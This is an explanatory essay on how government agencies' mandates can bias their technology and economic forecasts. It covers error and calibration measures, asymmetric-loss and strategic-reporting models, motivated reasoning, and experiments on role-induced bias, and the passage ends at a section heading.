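# Institutional mandates and bias in government technology assessments

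## Agency mandates, forecasts and what counts as bias

Officials who control exports want to know which new products a foreign army could use, research funders want to know which fields will matter in fifteen years, and energy departments want to know how much gas or solar power the country will have in thirty. Several governments have also set up institutes that test the most capable AI models. The people who make these assessments work for agencies with their own missions, and there has long been concern that those missions bias their assessments. In 1969 a panel of the National Academies observed that technology had come to depend on the missions and practices of executive agencies, and drew many of its examples of deficient assessment from the federal government. The Technology Assessment Act followed in 1972 and created an advisory office, OTA. In the Act, reprinted in OTA's *Technology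 Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Congress declared that the agencies then answering to it were not set up to provide timely, independently developed information about technology, and that it therefore had to find new means of securing "competent, unbiased information". That phrase is still in the U.S. Code, at *2 USC 471*.

An agency's mandate is the task that the law or its superiors give it, along with the clients and budget that come with that task. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016), in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, interviewed staff at eleven US agencies and compared each agency's goal with what it tries to forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides on export controls, looks at most five years ahead because it is concerned with products that are nearly ready for sale. The Air Force's research office,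 which awards grants, looks five to twenty years ahead. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, projects twenty or thirty years ahead for people who plan infrastructure. A mandate therefore shapes forecasts even when analysts make no mistakes, because it determines what they watch and how far ahead they look. These differences reflect a division of labour, and whether the forecasts are biased is a separate question.

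### Measurement, forecast, scenario, target

Agencies publish four kinds of number that readers often confuse.

A measurement describes the present or the past, such as how many barrels of oil a country pumped last year or what score an AI model earned on a test. Measurements can be wrong, and statisticians often revise them, but checking them doesn't require waiting for future events.

A forecast states what will happen, preferably by a date. Sylak-Glassman and her co-authors found no accepted definition of technology forecasting and defined it as predicting a technology's future characteristics or applications, usually within a set period. The boundary is unclear even in their own material. Many of the officials they met wanted help keeping up with existing technologies more than they wanted predictions. Sylak-Glassman and her co-authors classed this as short-term forecasting because the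 decisions at stake were about being prepared.

A scenario projects what follows from stated assumptions, without claiming that they will hold. *Energy Scenarios*, an MIT review (Paltsev, 2016), distinguishes a prediction of what will happen from a projection of what could happen under some conditions. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* likewise describes the projections in the agency's yearly outlook as statements of what might happen, given the assumptions and methods used. Scenarios commonly assume that policy will not change. For example, the "business as usual" category in data from the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2023) covers only policies that governments have already adopted.

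A target is a level that somebody has decided to reach. The UK government uses its energy projections to monitor progress against its emissions targets, which works only if projections and targets are kept separate, but they are often mixed. Paltsev points out that some scenarios start from a goal, such as a given concentration of carbon dioxide, and work backwards to the energy system that would meet it. On a chart, the result looks just like a forecast, though it isn't an estimate of what is likely.

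If a ministry sets a target of making 30 percent of the country's chips at home by 2030, a critic who records that figure as a forecast will mistake ambition for bias. But an agency whose central scenario misses in the same direction year after year can also deflect criticism by saying that it never made a forecast. It is fair to treat a scenario as a forecast when the agency presents it as the central case and its clients plan on it, after correcting for any stated assumption that failed. Usage supports this, as Paltsev treats "outlook", "forecast" and "scenario" as synonyms.

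### Error, bias and calibration

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* warns, and a reader has to check which convention is in use. Over n forecasts, two averages matter:

mean signed error = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − outcome|

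The vertical bars remove each error's plus or minus sign, so the mean absolute error gives the average size of the errors. The mean signed error shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. As a hypothetical example, two agencies forecast a country's battery output, in gigawatt-hours, over the same five years.

| Year | Outcome | Survey Office forecast | Error | Supply Ministry forecast | Error |
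|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | +8 | 43 | +3 |
| 2 | 46 | 40 | −6 | 53 | +7 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | +5 | 55 | +5 |
| 4 | 61 | 52 | −9 | 70 | +9 |
| 5 | 70 | 72 | +2 | 76 | +6 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 6 | | 6 |
| Mean signed error | | | 0 | | +6 |

The Survey Office and the Supply Ministry are both off by 6 on average, but only the ministry is biased, meaning that its errors tend in one direction over many forecasts. The Survey Office's overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

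*Error measures* gives a rule of thumb for detecting bias, which is to divide the running sum of the errors by the mean absolute error. A result that repeatedly falls outside the range from −4 to +4 suggests bias. The ministry scores 30 ÷ 6 = 5, and the Survey Office scores 0. Since the ratio can never exceed the number of forecasts, four errors on the same side cannot take it outside the range, however large they are, and five only just can. Even five are weak evidence if a single event caused them all. Forecasts made in 2005, 2006 and 2007 for output in 2009 would all have been affected by the same recession, so their errors are closer to one miss than to three.

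An agency's choice of accuracy measure can completely hide bias in its forecasts. EIA evaluates its past projections by their average absolute percentage difference from historical values, which doesn't show whether the projections were too high or too low. EIA does discuss direction in its current review, where it says its natural gas and coal price projections were generally too high.

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) uses "forecasting bias" to mean incompleteness in a forecaster's data or methods. This is one possible reason that forecasts tend to err in one direction. In the statistical sense, "bias" means only that tendency, whatever its cause.

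Many assessments, especially threat warnings, are stated as probabilities. The test for these is calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If an agency gives a 70 percent chance to each of twenty events, about fourteen should occur. If only six do, the agency has overstated the chances by 40 percentage points, an error with a direction, like the ministry's. Calibration also applies to ranges. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, gave about a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent over five years, a range it derived from the size of its own past errors (CBO 2023). One outcome cannot confirm or refute such a statement, but over many ranges of this kind, about two-thirds of the outcomes should fall inside.

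### Three mandates and the errors critics expect

Three kinds of mandate attract most of the suspicion of bias. One would expect an agency charged with self-sufficiency in energy, minerals or chips to overstate domestic supply, because the forecast is also a report on its own success. One would expect an agency that promotes an industry to forecast quantities that are too high and dates that are too early, so that the forecast year minus the actual year is negative. An agency that assesses threats would be expected to overstate a rival's capabilities, because a missed danger harms the agency far more than a false alarm does. Forecasters call this imbalance asymmetric loss.

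These predictions are less certain than they sound. A supply agency that wants a bigger budget might gain from forecasting a shortage. Threat analysts can overcorrect for past mistakes. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner 2019) recounts that George W. Bush wondered whether the intelligence agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq. An ingenious critic can find a motive for an error in either direction, so the hypothesis can be tested only if the expected direction is written down before anyone looks at the record.

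Nor does a lean in the expected direction prove that the mandate caused it. The mandate effect is the part of a bias that would change if the same analysts worked under a different mandate. Write B(m) for the mean signed error that a group of analysts would produce under mandate m, and B(m′) for the one they would produce, with the same evidence in front of them, under another mandate m′. Then:

mandate effect = B(m) − B(m′)

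We can observe at most one of the formula's two terms. The other depends on what would have happened if the Supply Ministry's analysts had gone to work at the Survey Office instead. The formula also can't compare a mandate with no mandate, because even a neutral statistics office has a task, clients and a budget. The effect of a mandate is therefore always relative to some alternative.

### Rival explanations

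The simplest alternative to bias as an explanation for forecast errors is shared ignorance. Between 1983 and 2018, CBO's five-year forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The average forecast of about fifty private forecasters was too high by 1.3 points. Neither CBO nor the private forecasters foresaw the long fall in rates. The National Research Council calls a related failing "communal ignorance" and attributes it both to missing knowledge and to groups whose members think alike. It also describes groups that are averse to recognising possible disruptions as they pursue their goals. In such groups, ignorance is hard to separate from bias, because an agency's mission can affect what its analysts never find out.

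Another possible explanation is that forecasters use cautious methods. Paltsev judges that energy scenarios overestimate how far the future will resemble the recent past, and he found that the IEA's oil price projections mostly followed the previous year's price. Forecasts made this way will be too low while a quantity rises and too high once it falls. A mandate effect should push forecasts in the same direction even after the trend reverses, so a reversal can help distinguish it from caution. This test can't be applied to some technologies because they only get cheaper and more common.

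Sometimes the agency answered a different question from the one its critics have in mind. CBO's January 2025 projection put that year's customs duties at $76 billion, and the government collected $195 billion. CBO (2026) attributes almost all of the gap to tariff increases after the projection date, which the agency does not try to predict, under a long-standing agreement with the congressional budget committees. Agencies also differ in which point of a distribution they report. CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, while the Federal Reserve's recent forecasts give the single most likely one. When a technology will probably spread slowly but might spread very fast, the most likely figure is below the middle one. Two honest agencies with identical beliefs would then publish different numbers, and the one reporting the most likely figure would be too low more than half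 the time. This kind of mismatch is not bias once the scorer corrects for it, though an agency's interests may still influence which question it chooses to answer.

Political orders can also bias assessments. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, distinguishes outright demands to change a conclusion from indirect pressure through repeated requests and officials' choice of questions. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, thinks outright demands are the easiest to recognise and perhaps the rarest. In a recent example of punishment, the Director of National Intelligence fired the heads of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, in 2025 after an assessment undercut the administration's legal case for deporting Venezuelan migrants (Curlee, 2026; Council on Foreign Relations). The influence of orders should change when the people who give them leave,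 whereas a mandate effect should outlast those people and requires neither orders nor dishonesty. EIA has some protection from orders, at least on paper. According to its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the law does not require any other federal official to approve its forecasts, so orders are a weaker explanation for its errors than for those of a ministry's policy staff. Analysts can also slant their work unprompted, to please superiors or to advance a policy they like, though Warner concedes that nobody knows how common this is.

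### Four comparisons

Since nobody can observe the analysts' other life, researchers look for stand-ins for B(m′), and each stand-in has its own weakness.

Comparing two agencies' answers to the same question controls for surprises, because both agencies face the same ones. The comparison can show a difference between the agencies before any outcome is known, but it can't show which is right or reveal a bias they share. The difference may also come from staff or methods rather than mandate, or from the agencies answering different questions. For US growth in 2026, the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, lists forecasts of 2.2 percent from CBO, 1.8 percent from the Federal Reserve and 3.2 percent from the White House budget office. The high White House figure is what one would expect from an office with a programme to promote, but part of the gap may arise because the White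 House assumes that the President's proposed budget will pass, whereas CBO assumes that current law stays in place.

Checking forecasts against outcomes is the only way to establish that a bias exists, but it does not show where the bias came from. It also requires a lot of data. CBO compares forecasts going back to 1976, and the more elaborate outside studies it cites still found no statistically significant bias in its short-term forecasts or the White House's. Few technologies have a record nearly that long. Some forecasts also change the outcomes they predict. A warning about a rival's weapon may prompt a treaty that stops the weapon, which makes the warning look exaggerated, and a promoter's boast may attract the investors who make it come true. Scenarios whose assumptions failed have no proper outcome to be checked against unless someone can estimate the effect of those failed assumptions,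 as CBO does when it adjusts its old budget projections for laws passed since.

Studying one agency before and after a change of mandate controls for more factors than comparing different agencies. The agency keeps its building, its models and, at first, most of its staff, so a sudden shift in the direction of its errors suggests that the mandate is responsible. But governments usually rewrite mandates after a crisis or scandal, which usually also brings a new director and new money and may have changed the technology's prospects. Staff who dislike the new task leave. A single change at one agency also provides only one before-and-after comparison, so coincidence is hard to rule out.

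Random assignment deals with most of this. An experimenter gives everyone the same evidence and randomly assigns each person to play either a promoter or a neutral assessor. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, the role must be the cause if the promoters' forecasts are higher by more than chance would explain. No other comparison measures the formula's two terms as directly. The drawback is that the setting is artificial. Someone who plays a ministry official for an afternoon has no career in the ministry, no budget that depends on the forecast, and no experience of defending last year's forecast to a minister. An experiment can therefore show that a role biases judgement, and by how much in that setting, but it can't show whether twenty years in an agency would increase the bias or whether professional habit and the fear of exposure would correct it.

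## Theory: how a mission can bend an honest forecast

An agency's forecasts can err in the same direction for decades without anyone on its staff lying or taking orders about the answer. Economists, psychologists and students of bureaucracy have proposed many explanations, and five are most relevant to technology assessment. When one kind of mistake has worse consequences than the other, a careful forecaster shifts the number towards the less harmful mistake. A forecaster who wants money or approval from the reader also has a reason to shift it. Somebody must choose which question to answer and what to compare the answer with, and those choices can affect the result. Analysts may examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Finally, an agency tends to attract people who already believe in its work, and their jobs then depend on its budget. All five can push forecasts the same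 way, so the direction of the errors isn't enough to identify the cause, but each should leave different traces elsewhere in the record.

### Asymmetric loss

Suppose that an agency must publish a single figure for the number of missiles a rival has. Every missile by which the figure falls short costs the agency an amount a, and every missile by which it is too high costs b. These costs might be lives, wasted money or embarrassment in front of a committee, because only their ratio matters for what follows. The analysts don't know the true number, Y, but they have a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible count. Write F(r) for the probability they give to the true number being r or less. If they report r, the cost they should expect is

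expected cost = a × E[max(Y − r, 0)] + b × E[max(r − Y, 0)]

where E stands for the average over their belief. To find the cheapest report, imagine raising r by one missile. With probability 1 − F(r) the true number is higher than the report, and the change saves a. With probability F(r) it isn't, and the change costs b. Raising the report pays until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

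a × (1 − F(r)) = b × F(r), and therefore F(r) = a / (a + b)

The best report is thus the a/(a + b) quantile of the analysts' belief, meaning that they think the truth has a probability of a/(a + b) of being at or below it. With equal penalties, this is the median. If underestimates carry three times the penalty of overestimates, it is the 75 percent quantile, so the analysts do best to publish a figure they think is probably too high.

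Suppose the belief about the missile count is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. That shape suits quantities that cannot fall below zero but may turn out to be several times larger than expected. Let the median be 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.8. The agency that fears underestimation reports the 75 percent quantile, which lies 0.674 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so its figure is 100 × e^(0.674 × 0.8), or about 172. An agency with the opposite fear reports the 25 percent quantile, about 58. The two figures differ by a factor of about three, although the agencies have the same evidence and the same belief. If better satellite pictures cut the standard deviation to 0.2, the two reports become 114 and 87.

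| What the agency reports | Standard deviation 0.8 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 53 | 96 |
| 25 percent quantile (overestimates cost three times as much) | 58 | 87 |
| Median (equal costs) | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 138 | 102 |
| 75 percent quantile (underestimates cost three times as much) | 172 | 114 |

The table also shows how much honest agencies can differ when they report different points of the same distribution. The most likely value, 53, is even lower than the forecast of the agency that fears overestimating. The mean signed error can also mislead. Over many such forecasts, an agency that always reported the median would be too high as often as too low, yet its average error would be −38, because the rare cases with very large numbers of missiles outweigh the rest. When outcomes can differ from forecasts by large multiples, it is safer to count how many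 forecasts were too high and how many too low, or to measure errors as ratios.

Asymmetric loss should therefore produce two patterns in an agency's errors. The agency that fears underestimation will overestimate about 75 percent of the time, however good its evidence is, but the size of its overestimates will increase with its uncertainty. They should be large for distant years and secretive countries, and small for next year's output of a factory that inspectors can visit.

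### Working back from errors to costs

Economists have also used the quantile formula in reverse, to infer a forecaster's losses from its errors. If three-quarters of an agency's forecasts were too high, that is the record one would expect from an agency that minds underestimates three times as much as overestimates. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) turned this into a statistical method in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*. They assume that a forecaster uses the available information well and has a loss function of a certain general shape, then estimate how lopsided the losses must be to produce the observed errors. Their parameter, α, corresponds to a/(a + b). In the simplest version, where the loss rises in proportion to the size of the error, the estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high.

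They applied the method to forecasts of government budget balances in the G7 countries, including twenty years of forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). For Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, 15 or 17 of the 20 current-year forecasts for each country predicted a larger deficit than the government ran. The estimates imply that the IMF forecasts as though underestimating these countries' deficits were at least three times as bad as overestimating them. An institution that lends to governments in trouble might well have that preference. But the IMF had the same mandate towards all seven countries, and the estimates showed no such preference in its forecasts for France and the opposite preference in those for Canada. Something particular to each country must have contributed, whether politics, the course of its economy or luck in a sample of twenty.

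In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), the same three economists studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Ninety of the forecasters were too low on average. The standard test of whether forecasters use information well assumes that they treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and 29 of the 108 failed it at a threshold where chance alone would produce about five failures. When the economists allowed the two kinds of error to have different weights, the failures dropped to roughly the number that chance would produce. The weights didn't have to be very unequal, since most estimates of α fell between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, overestimates get one and a half times the weight of underestimates.

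A smaller survey that listed forecasters' employers bears more directly on mandates. The six academics came closest to treating forecasts that were too high and too low as equally bad. The hypothesis that forecasters treat both errors equally and use information well was rejected for none of the academics, one of the twelve forecasters in industry and six of the fifteen in banking. This is what one would expect if employers' interests affect forecasts, but Elliott and colleagues rightly call the sample very small.

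In all such estimates, a mistaken belief can produce the same record as a cautious report. Analysts at one agency might believe that the median is 100 but publish 172 to be safe. Analysts at another might rely on a defector who exaggerates, sincerely believe that the median is 172, and publish that. The two agencies make identical errors, so the method assigns both an α of 0.75, but only the cautious agency's α reflects how it weighs underestimates against overestimates.

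Elliott and colleagues partly answer this by checking whether a single α fits the forecaster's errors under different circumstances. One can group the forecasts by something the forecaster knew at the time, such as whether last year's forecast had been too high. A cautious forecaster who uses that knowledge properly will be too high equally often in both groups. If a forecaster is too high 95 percent of the time in one group and 55 percent in the other, no single α can explain the errors, and the test rejects caution as the explanation. But the test cannot detect exaggeration by the defector that inflates every estimate equally, and with only a few dozen forecasts per person it also misses much of what it should catch. Patton and Timmermann showed that one can still test forecasts when the forecaster's loss function is unknown, but this requires stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

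So past errors can show roughly which quantile an agency has been publishing, but not why. The best evidence of the reason would be the analysts' private estimates, since the cautious agency has an estimate of 100 in its files and the misled one does not. Where the files are closed, it helps to watch how the agency's forecasts change as its stated uncertainty narrows. The cautious agency's published figure should drift back towards 100, whereas the misled agency's range can close in on 172.

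### The defence that a slanted number suits the decision

Someone at the cautious agency could reply that 172 is the right number to publish because defence planners are the ones who read it. If each missing missile would hurt them three times as much as each surplus one, they should plan for 172. With a surplus missile counted as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 196 units if they plan for 100 and 165 if they plan for 172.

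The defence depends on a single reader with a single decision, and on the agency knowing and sharing the consequences of a wrong forecast for that reader. Agencies often face different consequences. A warning agency suffers when an attack surprises the country, while other departments pay for the weapons bought in response to a false alarm, so the three-to-one ratio may reflect the agency's exposure to blame more than the danger to the country. Published figures also have other readers. For an arms-control negotiator or a finance official who minds overestimates and underestimates equally, using 172 instead of 100 raises the expected error by a quarter, from 79 missiles to 99.

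Readers who don't know that a forecast is slanted can make the error worse by adding their own margin. A planner who takes 172 for the median, and who also fears a shortfall three times as much as a surplus, will multiply by the same factor again and plan for 294, though the agency's own analysts saw only a 9 percent chance that the true number would be that high. If a third official does the same, the figure becomes 505. Sceptical readers can err the other way, since someone who assumes that every warning agency inflates its figures will cut an honest 100 to 58. Even a reader who knows that the agency uses a three-to-one ratio can't undo the slant without also knowing how uncertain the analysts were. If the reader assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 when it was 0.8, they will cut 172 only to 150.

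An agency can avoid this by publishing the distribution. In the missile example, it would give a 10 percent chance of fewer than 36 missiles, 25 percent of fewer than 58, 50 percent of more than 100, 25 percent of more than 172 and 10 percent of more than 279. The planner can then use the 75 percent quantile, 172, and the negotiator can use the median, 100, and neither has to guess which errors the agency feared. Whoever bears the consequences of an error decides how much safety margin to allow. Outsiders can also check the agency's calibration later.

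Officials object, with some reason, that ministers want one number and that newspapers will quote the top of any range. An agency can partly address this by labelling its figure, for instance as the 75 percent quantile for planning purposes. A harder problem is that an anxious agency can stretch the upper end of its distribution as easily as it can raise a single figure. Doing so will worsen its forecasting record, though, because fewer outcomes will fall in the stretched part than the stated probabilities imply. Publishing a distribution also does not help the agency with the lying defector, because that agency's whole distribution is in the wrong place.

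### Reports to a superior or a funder

In the missile example, the agency cares about being wrong, but an official may care more about what the reader does next. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows more than a decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. They proved that the adviser reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies, and that advice can be more precise when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in a proof, and the theorem still holds.

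A standard version of the model shows why precise advice breaks down. A research office knows what a programme is worth on a scale from 0 to 100. The ministry knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants to grant exactly what the programme is worth. The office wants the grant to be 10 higher. If the ministry believed precise figures, an office with a programme worth 50 would claim 60, the ministry would learn to subtract 10, the office would claim 70, and so on until the figures were uninformative. The arrangement is stable if the office reports only "low", meaning below 30, or "high". The ministry then grants 15 for a low programme and 65 for a high one, the middle of each range. An office whose programme is worth exactly 30 would like 40, halfway between the two grants, so it has no preference. An office with a weaker programme prefers 15 and one with a stronger programme prefers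 65, so neither gains by lying.

The number of possible grades depends on how far the office's preferences differ from the ministry's. If the office wants only 2 points more than the ministry, up to five grades are possible, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it wants 25 points more, its reports convey no information. The grades also get wider towards the top, so a promoter's most enthusiastic claims are the least informative.

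The ministry in this model allows for bias in the forecasts, so its grants are right on average but less precise. The published numbers may therefore be too high even when the decisions that experienced readers base on them are not. Signs of strategic reporting would include vague language, a few broad grades that rarely change, and a finance ministry that routinely marks down another department's projections. The bias misleads in one direction only those outsiders who take the figures literally, possibly including investors, journalists or a legislature without its own staff.

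Government analysts usually can't invent data, however, so a different family of models fits them better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can say anything with models in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second kind, a suspicious reader can treat each gap as bad news, which pushes the adviser to fill it. That works only if the reader knows what the adviser could have shown, and readers of classified assessments rarely do.

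Analysts also write for the people who judge their work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines firms that can't measure a worker's output directly and rely on a supervisor's opinion of it. A worker whose report agrees with the supervisor's existing view looks competent, so the worker has a reason to lean that way. Forecasts about 2045 are an extreme case of output that can't be measured directly, since the outcome will arrive long after the annual review. If three analysts privately estimate 90, 100 and 110, and each moves halfway towards a director known to believe 150, they will report 120, 125 and 130. The average rises by 25 and the range halves, which looks to the director like three independent confirmations.

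In Prendergast's model, firms may do best to give up performance pay, because workers with less to gain from a good rating have less reason to conform. Civil service pay scales already have some of this effect, though promotion still depends on superiors. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can make a worker both work hard and report truthfully. Both models are of firms, and a ministry has much less freedom to set such terms.

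Conformity of this kind should be visible when directors change. If the forecasts move towards the new director's known opinions within a year or two while the evidence stays the same, the slant came from the person in charge. Political orders would produce the same pattern. The slant is a mandate effect only if successive directors hold the same opinion because of the job, as may happen when every energy minister in turn has promised self-sufficiency.

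### Choosing the question and the comparison

Some slanted assessments contain no errors. For example, a ministry might report that domestic chip output rose 40 percent in a year, while a critic reports that output is a third of the leading foreign producer's. Both figures can be correct. A table of forecast errors won't reveal the slant, because it comes from what the agency chose to measure.

Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses what to learn before giving advice. If the expert may also make the decision, he studies what serves his own purposes and acts on it. If he has to advise someone else, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such self-serving research, which leaves both worse off. Under some conditions, that prospect leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both, and asking for his advice then works better than letting him decide.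 For agencies, this suggests that having to persuade an outsider can improve the choice of question as well as the honesty of the answer. An agency that both assesses a technology and decides on its funding does not have to persuade an outsider.

An assessment can also be biased because the assessor ignores the benefit of doing nothing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal, who may reject them all. The agent shares the principal's preferences, except that he gives no weight to the benefit the principal would get from choosing none. When that benefit is moderate, the agent steers towards the project that will look better once he has recommended it, even if another would be better for both of them. A space agency comparing three launch vehicles could act this way without favouring any manufacturer, because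 it wants to avoid a decision to build no rocket.

Evidence of this mechanism would appear in the questions an agency chooses to study. A researcher could collect the agency's reports over many years, record the baseline, time span and rival technology used in each, and check whether these choices regularly favoured the mission. Comparing two agencies' reports on the same technology would also help. A single odd baseline proves little, because analysts often inherit one from an old report, and a statute may prescribe it. A baseline that changes in the year when the old one stopped making the programme look good is stronger evidence.

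### Harder scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Analysts' wishes can also bias what they believe, so that even a faithfully reported forecast is slanted. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for supporting facts and rules without noticing that the search is one-sided, and so still think they are being objective. Because they need a justification, people accept conclusions they dislike when the evidence is overwhelming. Wishes should therefore bias forecasts most for new technologies, where a reasonable case exists for almost any number.

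One-sided checking can slant a result even if every step is defensible. Suppose an agency has twenty studies of some quantity whose true value is 100. Ten put it at 120, which suits the agency, and ten at 80. Three studies in each group have a serious flaw. The staff check all of the unwelcome studies and discard three. They check the welcome ones less thoroughly and discard one. Nine high studies and seven low ones remain, and they average 102.5. An auditor who reviewed the four rejections would find each one justified, because the error comes from the two flawed high studies that the staff accepted.

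The slant in this example is small, but more evidence doesn't remove it. Two thousand studies of the same quality, checked in the same way, would also average 102.5, but the analysts would grow more confident and narrow their published range until 100 fell outside it. Under asymmetric loss, by contrast, the slant fades as uncertainty falls. Studies with fewer flaws would reduce the slant here, as would applying the same checks to both groups.

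Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the research in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and found the clearest evidence for biased evaluation of information, and weaker evidence that people selectively remember what suits them. People may also apply different standards of comparison depending on which conclusion they favour, so an analyst can choose a convenient baseline without intending to bias the forecast.

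The review also describes the observational equivalence problem. People often want their existing beliefs to be true, so hard scrutiny of an unwelcome report may come from either the wish or the belief. An analyst who has spent ten years watching a rival hide weapons has good reason to doubt a report that it has none. Some scholars consider it rational to be harder on evidence that contradicts a well-founded view. Others answer that people choose which sources to trust, so their earlier views may already be biased. Experimenters have begun to measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. An agency can address this problem by having reviewers judge a study's methods before they see its result, because reviewers who don't know the result can't favour it for either reason.

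Colleagues don't necessarily correct one another's optimism. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled organisations whose members care about their shared prospects and choose how to interpret and recall public news. Denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the rest. If the managers of a failing reactor programme keep spending, its prospects get worse, and facing the facts becomes more painful for everyone else whose career depends on it. Internal papers in such an agency would be as optimistic as the published forecast, whereas under strategic reporting they should be less optimistic.

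### Recruitment and budgets

Officials also have different motives before they join an agency. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, tried to predict how government bureaus behave from the motives of their officials. In his account, zealots are devoted to a narrow cause, as the American officer Billy Mitchell was to military aircraft. Advocates are loyal to something broader, and conservers mainly want to keep the position they have. Zealots who join a promotional agency can be expected to forecast too much change too soon. Conservers fear change and can be expected to forecast too little of it wherever they work, which makes them hard to tell apart from analysts who use cautious methods.

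Graham Allison's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), did much to popularise the idea that officials' views follow from their positions. For example, he thought the US Air Force's constant search for new manned bombers was predictable, because its officers rose through years of service to the flying mission, worked among other flyers and received information that focused on enemy aircraft. He also noted that the Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first budget, which gave it about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of military spending. If an agency defends its share of spending, it can have a reason to exaggerate even when its budget grows.

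This account explains past forecasts better than it predicts new ones. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of each of Allison's models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". With forecasts, the difficulty is that a motive can be found for an error in either direction. An air force that wants a new bomber could gain from calling enemy air defences strong, because the old bombers will no longer get through, or weak, because bombers then remain a better buy than missiles. Predicting the direction of the error requires knowing which argument the budget committee was hearing that year. Where the agency's interest does affect the forecast, the slant should grow when a rival agency threatens the programme and ease once the funds are safe.

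Recruitment should have a steadier effect, which appears in private estimates as well as published ones, survives a change of director, and fades only as staff retire. It falls outside the mandate effect as defined earlier, which compares the same analysts under two mandates. The mission attracted these analysts, but a different mission wouldn't change the beliefs they brought with them. Experiments that assign roles at random will miss this effect because random assignment removes it. Staff who change agencies are better evidence. If an analyst moves from an energy ministry to a statistics office and keeps forecasting as before, the slant was the analyst's own. A shift soon after the move, with no new evidence to explain it, means the old job caused the slant.

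## Controlled experiments on assigned roles and expert judgement

The randomised experiments closest to a government agency's situation are mostly about lawsuits, because a trial has two sides with opposite interests, the same evidence for both and often a number to estimate.

### The same court file, read from two sides

In the 1990s a group of economists and legal scholars ran a series of experiments based on a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each participant read the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports. The experimenters randomly made one person in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge who had read the same file had awarded. Predictions close to the true award, $30,560, earned money or marks towards a course grade. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle out of court, and each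 five minutes of delay cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

As in the formula for the mandate effect, subtracting the defendants' mean signed error from the plaintiffs' leaves only the effect of the role, because the judge's award is the same for both and cancels out. In one group of 26 pairs, the gap between the two sides was $21,783, or about 71 percent of the actual award. Without a third group of neutral readers, the gap can't show whether the plaintiffs guessed too high, the defendants too low, or both. If the two roles bias guesses equally in opposite directions, each side would differ from a neutral assessor by only about half the gap.

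*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, reports the most informative version of the experiment, which varied when participants learned their role. Some learned which side they were on only after reading the file, just before the negotiation. They showed no self-serving bias and settled more often than those who had known their role from the start. Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, so the difference must have arisen earlier, while they were reading. This fits motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits them. Agency analysts always know their employer's mission before they open a file, like the participants who knew their role from the start.

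In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when people knew their role before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect under tighter laboratory control. They also found that participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour completely accounted for the drop in settlements. The replication therefore supports the explanation better than it supports the size of the original effect, and the 71 percent figure is probably a high estimate.

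Babcock and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Telling people about it had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. In an experiment with 98 business students, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. Only 23 pairs listed weaknesses, so the remaining gap is uncertain by about $12,000 either way, and the exercise may have removed the bias entirely or left more than half of it in place.

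### Forensic experts who believed they had a client

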